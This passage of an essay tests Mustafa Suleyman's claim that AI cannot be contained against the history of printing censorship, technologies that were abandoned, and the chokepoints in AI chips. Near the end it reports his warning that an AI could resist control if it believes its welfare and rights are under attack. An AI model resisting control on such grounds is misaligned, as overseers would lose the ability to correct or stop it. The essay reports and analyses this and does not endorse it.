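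Saying that the prohibition worked for three centuries would overstate its effect, because for much of that time it is unclear whether anyone wanted to print in a colony that had few readers and got books by ship. After 1750 there is no such doubt, because a trained printer wanted to work in Rio and the Crown refused. Brazil did not have a press for another 58 years. The ban ended because the Portuguese court had fled to Rio to escape Napoleon and needed a printer to govern, not because a smuggler or rebel broke it.

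The Crown was much worse at keeping out foreign print. It banned the *Correio*, a magazine that supported the revolutions in Spanish America, and renewed the ban several times until 1817. The John Carter Brown Library calls the ban useless. The magazine's editor was so respected in Brazil that after independence in 1822 the new state made him its special ambassador to Britain.

### The Catholic Church and forbidden books

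The Church was one of the press's first big customers, ordering papal bulls, indulgences and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks. When Protestants used the press against it, the Church targeted particular books and authors. It issued its Index of Prohibited Books in 1559 and abandoned it only in 1966. Enforcement depended on local governments. *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, by Comino, Galasso and Graziano, explains that printers in Venice faced hardly any censorship until 1547, when a shift in European power changed the republic's relationship with the papacy. The Church could also reward obedient printers. Christophe Plantin of Antwerp, who obtained a licence, published more than forty editions of one approved prayer book.

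To find out whether the censorship worked, Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, in *Freedom of the Press*, digitised records of all the books the Church censored during the Counter-Reformation, its campaign against Protestantism. The records include titles, authors, printers and places of printing. In a later summary, Becker and colleagues (2022) conclude that the Church succeeded in its main aim of quelling dissent but lost creative minds in the process. Some books escaped the censors by going underground, and others came from presses beyond their reach, according to the University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation*. Censorship can still serve the censor's purpose if it makes such books rarer and riskier to own.

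The Index came too late to control the effects of printing in much of northern Europe, where the Reformation had already happened. It probably helped keep other regions Catholic, but so did armies and inquisitors, and it is hard to say how much was due to the Index. Low literacy had not protected the Church either, since Protestants read their tracts aloud in public and printed pictures mocking the pope.

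### Why East Asian printers kept their woodblocks

Movable type spread slowly in China and Japan, though no ban held it back. Bi Sheng invented it in eleventh-century China, some 400 years before Gutenberg, but woodblocks remained the main way to print until the nineteenth century. To make a block, a scribe wrote the page on thin paper, a workman pasted it face down on wood, and carvers cut away everything but the writing. The printer then inked the block and pressed paper onto it by hand. This method required wood and skilled labour, but no press or stock of type. Printers could also keep the blocks and print more copies when needed, which suited texts that never changed.

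Script also mattered. Angeles (2016) argues in *The great divergence and the economics of printing* that it was rational for the Chinese to prefer woodblocks to type because their writing system had thousands of characters. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the Tanguts, whose empire lay in what is now north-central China, had a script of more than 5,000 characters and adopted movable type enthusiastically. Koreans also used it extensively to print Chinese texts. Kornicki notes in *Printing Technologies and Book Production in Seventeenth-Century Japan* that the Tangut and Korean governments promoted type, while China's did not until the eighteenth century, though it is unclear why they differed. Even in Korea and among the Tanguts, type never replaced woodblocks.

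Japanese printers went further and gave type up. It arrived in the 1590s, began to decline in the 1620s and had more or less gone by the middle of the seventeenth century. Kornicki compares two popular medical books that publishers first printed with type and then with blocks. He argues that they switched because Japanese readers expected glosses, small reading aids beside the main text, which were much easier to carve than to set in type. Type replaced blocks only after 1868, when it came back with steam-powered presses.

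Japanese publishers had movable type but dropped it for two centuries for sound business reasons, so the absence of Turkish printing is weak evidence that an Ottoman sultan forbade it. Japan's example also complicates premise 1, since it shows that a technology can reach a country and then be replaced by an older and cheaper one.

### Every limit ended

Suleyman has a strong reply, which is that every one of these limits ended. England stopped licensing printers, Brazil got its presses, the Ottomans eventually printed in Turkish, and the Church gave up the Index. No ruler limited printing permanently, so these cases don't refute premise 2 as he words it.

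But that wording was always easy to satisfy, and Suleyman's explanation doesn't fit well with how the limits ended. He says resisters lose because demand overwhelms them, whereas here the authorities mostly changed their minds. The Commons disliked a monopoly, the Portuguese court needed a printer, and Ahmed III granted a licence to a member of his palace staff.

All these authorities failed to contain printing in Suleyman's hard sense, but the English and Portuguese Crowns and the Catholic Church had real success in his soft sense. Some of that success lasted longer than a lifetime, and a century is a long delay if the purpose of containment is to gain time.

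Delaying the spread of printing helped only if someone used the time well, and the Stationers used it largely to sell expensive, badly printed books. The limits were also local. English officials could break up a press in London but not one in Amsterdam, and the Portuguese Crown could send Fonseca home, but this didn't affect the printers of the *Correio*.

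## Whether the history of printing shows that AI cannot be contained

Suleyman sometimes states his historical law without qualification. "The whole historical drift of technology is that it has never been contained," he says in Roland Berger's *AI and society*, an interview in which the printing press is one of his examples. "Never" is too strong, since licensing and censorship held printing back for long periods in some places. But even if every past attempt at containment had failed, that would not settle what happens with AI. Suleyman would still need premise 3, that AI is the same kind of technology as the earlier ones and has four features that make it harder to contain.

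### What the list of twenty-four leaves out

The list of general-purpose technologies comes from the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar. In *Economic Transformations* (2005), they define such a technology partly as one that "eventually comes to be widely used", which excludes any technology that failed to spread. To find out how often promising technologies spread, someone would have to list the candidates before anyone knew the outcome, and then count both the successes and the failures.

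Some technologies have failed to spread. James Dewar, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, mentions two in *The Information Age and the Printing Press* (1998): dirigibles, for which people once had laughably high hopes, and space travel, which has stayed too expensive for all but a few.

A defender of Suleyman could reply that economists can call a young technology general-purpose without waiting for the outcome if it already has a great many uses. The IMF has more or less done this with AI. Dewar made a similar early judgment about networked computers. He predicted that by 2010 about half of US households would have a computer and 30% would be online. He called this forecast very conservative, and the real shares turned out to be much higher.

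This reply works well enough for AI, which already has so many uses that its spread can be predicted without a list of older inventions, but it supports the general law less well. People who applied the label early would have picked some technologies that stalled, such as nuclear power, which engineers in the 1950s expected to drive aircraft as well as light cities. A wide range of uses also predicts only that many people will want some version of a technology. Electricity is almost everywhere, but very few people can get a reactor. Similarly, AI could be in every office while only a few people have access to the most dangerous models.

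### Technologies that people gave up

A fair count would also include technologies that people could have pursued and didn't. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas describes dozens in *Paths Untaken* (2022) and elsewhere mentions a longer list of about 160 candidates, many of which need more study. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it.

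According to Maas, nobody pursued mechanised sawmills in England for centuries because of a widespread and mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed them. If so, what people believe about a technology's prospects can matter as much as the law, and this could also be true of a belief that nothing can stop AI. The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, quoted in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), doubt that technology drives history but think that influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences".

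Some of Maas's examples are weak. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation. Many of the abandoned weapons were expensive and not obviously useful. Maas accepts that motives are hard to untangle and finds treaties, public pressure or genuine concern about risk in only a few cases. He also thinks his survey may have missed cases, since a technology that nobody built leaves few records.

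AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test, looking for cases in which somebody could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms to others. Katja Grace, a founder of AI Impacts, gives some candidates in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Hardly any country pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of people, though no treaty binds them all and a country might gain an advantage from it. US regulators also blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. The vaccine case shows that restraint is possible even when the benefits are huge, which is also a good reason to be careful about what one restrains.

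Suleyman himself discusses nuclear weapons as the exception. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and states abandoned most of them. Nine countries have the weapons now, or roughly one for every four programmes. Cost and complexity, which Suleyman emphasises along with deliberate policy, probably explain some of this, but they cannot easily explain why fairly rich states stopped after starting.

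Much of this may not carry over to AI. A government forgoes no sales by giving up a bomb, while an AI company can sell each model to fund the next. Inspectors can also look for the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb requires, whereas a copied model is a file. Maas himself says that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to build and produced nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He finds these conditions absent or weaker for AI. This is a better argument for Suleyman's pessimism than the list of pickaxes and planes, because it explains why AI might be harder to restrain.

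### How a press differs from a model

Whether printing is a useful guide depends on what someone is trying to contain. Only a few companies train the leading AI models, at an enormous cost that far exceeds what a printing press required. But once a company has published a model's weights, anyone can copy them almost for free, which is much easier than printing a book.

| | Printing around 1500 | Training a leading model | Copying an open-weight model |
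|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of entry | Four to ten years of a craftsman's wages, plus paper | Affordable for a few companies and states | Almost nothing to download, much more to run |
| How know-how travels | With trained workers | With staff and published research | Largely in the files |
| Ease of copying | Slow, since each press needs type and skilled hands | Slow and expensive | Fast and exact |
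| Scarce inputs | Skilled typecasters and capital | Advanced chips from very few suppliers | None to copy, chips to run |
| States that matter | Many rival kingdoms and cities | Mainly the United States and China | Any with internet access |
| People needed for serious harm | Many readers | One careless or hostile developer | Possibly one user |

Suleyman is right that copied software is harder to contain than a heavy machine. Buying a book did not give a reader a press, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it themselves. Officials cannot destroy it as they could a press, and the company that released it cannot take it back.

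Running the model is harder. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the files take up about a terabyte. That fits on a cheap disk, but holding it in fast memory would take at least thirteen of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each. A criminal could rent those chips, though the cloud provider might notice. Engineers can also often compress a model to fit on fewer chips.

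Suleyman's argument fails for the training of leading AI models, which is easier to restrict than printing was. Early printers could buy the lead, tin, antimony and paper they needed from many sellers. AI developers need chips that pass through only one or two companies at several stages of production. They also need large data centres, which are much harder to hide than a press in a cellar.

A private contract has shown that a cap on computing can restrain one of the richest companies in the world, even when it very much wants to exceed it. Under its deal with OpenAI, Microsoft could not pursue its own research on artificial general intelligence or train a model beyond a set amount of computing, Fortune (2025) reports. Suleyman, who ran Microsoft's AI division, called this "a big limitation". Microsoft was getting out of these restrictions by November 2025, when he announced a team to build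 superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human performance. Like the Stationers' privileges in England, the restrictions were meant to divide up a market, not to keep anyone safe.

Containing AI would also require fewer states to agree than containing printing did. A printer who fled one ruler could work in dozens of other cities, whereas most frontier AI is developed in two countries. But those countries are rivals, and each fears that restraining its own development would benefit the other.

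The last row of the table gives the strongest reason to think that AI needs tighter limits than printing did. A heretical book needed readers, so a censor who kept it from nine readers in ten had done most of the job. Suppose instead that a model could help one person cause a catastrophe. If N people have the model and each has a chance p of misusing it that way in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

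1 − (1 − p)^N

If p were one in a thousand, a number chosen only for illustration, the yearly risk with a thousand holders would be 63%. If a government could cut the number of holders to a hundred, the risk would fall to about 10%. But if there were ten thousand holders, the same 90% cut would only lower the risk from nearly 100% to 63%. So partial success in restricting AI, like that of English and Portuguese rulers with printing, could be very valuable if it came early, but much less valuable once a dangerous model had spread widely.

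### Spread and restraint in 2026

The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind the strongest closed ones. If nobody interfered with later releases, a dangerous ability would stay with a few companies for roughly that long. American companies release open-weight models too, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in August 2025. Suleyman's loop of competition and falling cost is running much faster than it did for books, with companies now giving away models not far behind the ones their rivals sell.

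Governments have also shown that they can interfere, at least with closed models. According to Parekh's newsletter post *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026), the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricted OpenAI's. This was possible because customers reach those models through the companies' own computers. The same order would not have removed an open-weight model from the machines of people who had already downloaded it, and it could not have stopped the Chinese developers who release many of the best open-weight models.

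Anthropic has tried restraint on its own. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has published an essay describing steps Anthropic has taken unilaterally. Such steps gain little time if competitors are close behind, because another company may soon release whatever Anthropic holds back.

A slowdown by all the leading companies could do much more, and many people inside them want that option. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They write that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not yet exist. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that by the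 end of November, OpenAI's leaders were calling on AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards before each increase in capability.

Agreement on a slowdown will be difficult. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, argues in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies' competing incentives could make one unlikely. China has called the American proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Suleyman described these incentives in 2023, and they are a better guide to whether AI can be contained than the history of Gutenberg's press.

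The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are less worried about speed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate the invention of AI methods from their adoption, which they expect to be slow because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to rearrange their factories. Printing was similar. Dewar notes that the technology was largely in place after fifty years, but its important effects were not clear for more than a century.

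Slow adoption would give governments time to deal with lost jobs or bad medical software. It helps less against a single malicious user, who does not have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can enforce limits on who has AI, and would rather strengthen the defences that an attacker has to get through, such as computer security. This makes sense where the defences are good, as with software that can be patched quickly. It is less reassuring for an engineered pandemic, because defences against one take years to build.

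### The ten steps and their critics

Suleyman's plan for containment includes safety research, audits, choke points, licensing and treaties. He also wants critics of AI to help build it, companies to pursue more than profit, governments to develop technology themselves, researchers to share a culture of caution, and the public to organise. The last of his ten steps is to make the other nine work together.

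Suleyman's claims about slowing AI are more modest than his talk of containment suggests. Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs, in *AI's Wave* (2024), a review for Issues in Science and Technology, quote a passage in which he expects a slowdown to be possible, at least for a while and in certain fields, and he adds that buying time is invaluable. The history of printing partly supports his claim that a slowdown is possible, but it doesn't support the idea that a government could shut the technology down for good.

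Mitcham and Fuchs think historians would find the wave metaphor simplistic. It misses cases like that of Japanese printers, who adopted movable type and then went back to woodblocks. But Mitcham and Fuchs object mainly to Suleyman's proposals. He calls for an "Apollo program" on safety, and they reply with the economist Richard Nelson's distinction between putting a man on the moon and raising people out of poverty. A moon landing is a hard engineering problem, but everyone can tell when it has succeeded, whereas AI safety also involves rival companies and states that disagree about what counts as success. Mitcham and Fuchs ask whether Suleyman is guilty of the "pessimism aversion" he finds in others, his term for the habit of looking away from bad news.

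Worley, the Air University reviewer, considers most or all of the steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of their cost and the bureaucracy involved. That now looks too dismissive of some steps. Amodei has promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, which is a large part of what Suleyman meant by audits. But one company's promise is far from a working system, so Worley may still be right about the plan as a whole.

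Peter Khooshabeh and Robert Underwood raise a different objection in their 2025 review for Joint Force Quarterly: Suleyman relies too much on the nation-state, since no single country can expect to contain technologies that almost anyone could eventually use. He does call for a treaty, but they think real cooperation would require states to give up some sovereignty, and he doesn't explain why states would agree to that.

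The history of printing bears most directly on licensing. In 2023 Suleyman argued that governments should license powerful AI systems, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023). In the Roland Berger interview, he says that no element of containment has obvious precedents, but press licensing is surely a precedent for AI licensing. England could enforce press licensing largely because the Stationers profited from it. AI licensing might be enforceable for the same reason and have the same fault of favouring licence holders, since the first licences would probably go to companies like Microsoft.

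Dewar used printing to argue against this kind of control. He wanted governments to leave the internet unregulated because societies that regulated the press "suffered and continue to suffer". His view is hard to reconcile with Suleyman's. If regulation did lasting damage by holding back printing, Suleyman cannot count it as a simple failure.

### What Suleyman has said since the book

Since 2025 Suleyman has focused more on what kind of AI to build. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he writes that a self-improving system would need to be contained "constantly, in perpetuity", and that he has met nobody with a reassuring plan. He proposes "humanist superintelligence", meaning systems for particular fields such as medicine, with real limits on their autonomy. These should be easier to control than one system that can do everything.

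This would help with a problem he had raised two years earlier. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023), he listed questions for judging whether a technology can be contained, including whether it has viable alternatives (quoted in *Lessons from Mustafa Suleyman*). Governments could ban CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, partly because cheaper and safer refrigerants existed. Humanist superintelligence is meant to provide a safer alternative in AI.

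His main evidence that it could work is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that solved 85% of a set of very difficult diagnostic cases, while doctors solved about 20% at best. But MAI-DxO got that result by directing o3, a general model from OpenAI, so the narrow product that might satisfy a hospital still depended on somebody building a general one. Suleyman also concedes that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster, which he calls a collective action problem.

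In December 2025, Suleyman pledged that Microsoft would stop development if its AI began to threaten humanity, according to Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience*. As with Anthropic's unilateral steps, the value of the pledge depends heavily on what competitors do.

Suleyman's latest warnings are about AI that resists control, a danger with no precedent in the history of printing. In September 2026 he criticised Anthropic for training its model Claude to expect that it may be conscious. He argues that an AI could become impossible to control if it thinks its welfare and rights are under attack (reported in Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*). He is not a neutral critic, because Microsoft invests in Anthropic and wants to stop paying for its models.

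That same week he published a code of conduct for Microsoft's models and called on the leading companies to coordinate. He told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that this means "disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". He said the companies must first find a neutral evaluator, decide what the evaluator may see, set a date and settle the details with regulators. Herrera adds that nobody has explained how the parties to a pause would be monitored, and that companies may need government consent to avoid breaking US antitrust law. Suleyman declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact.
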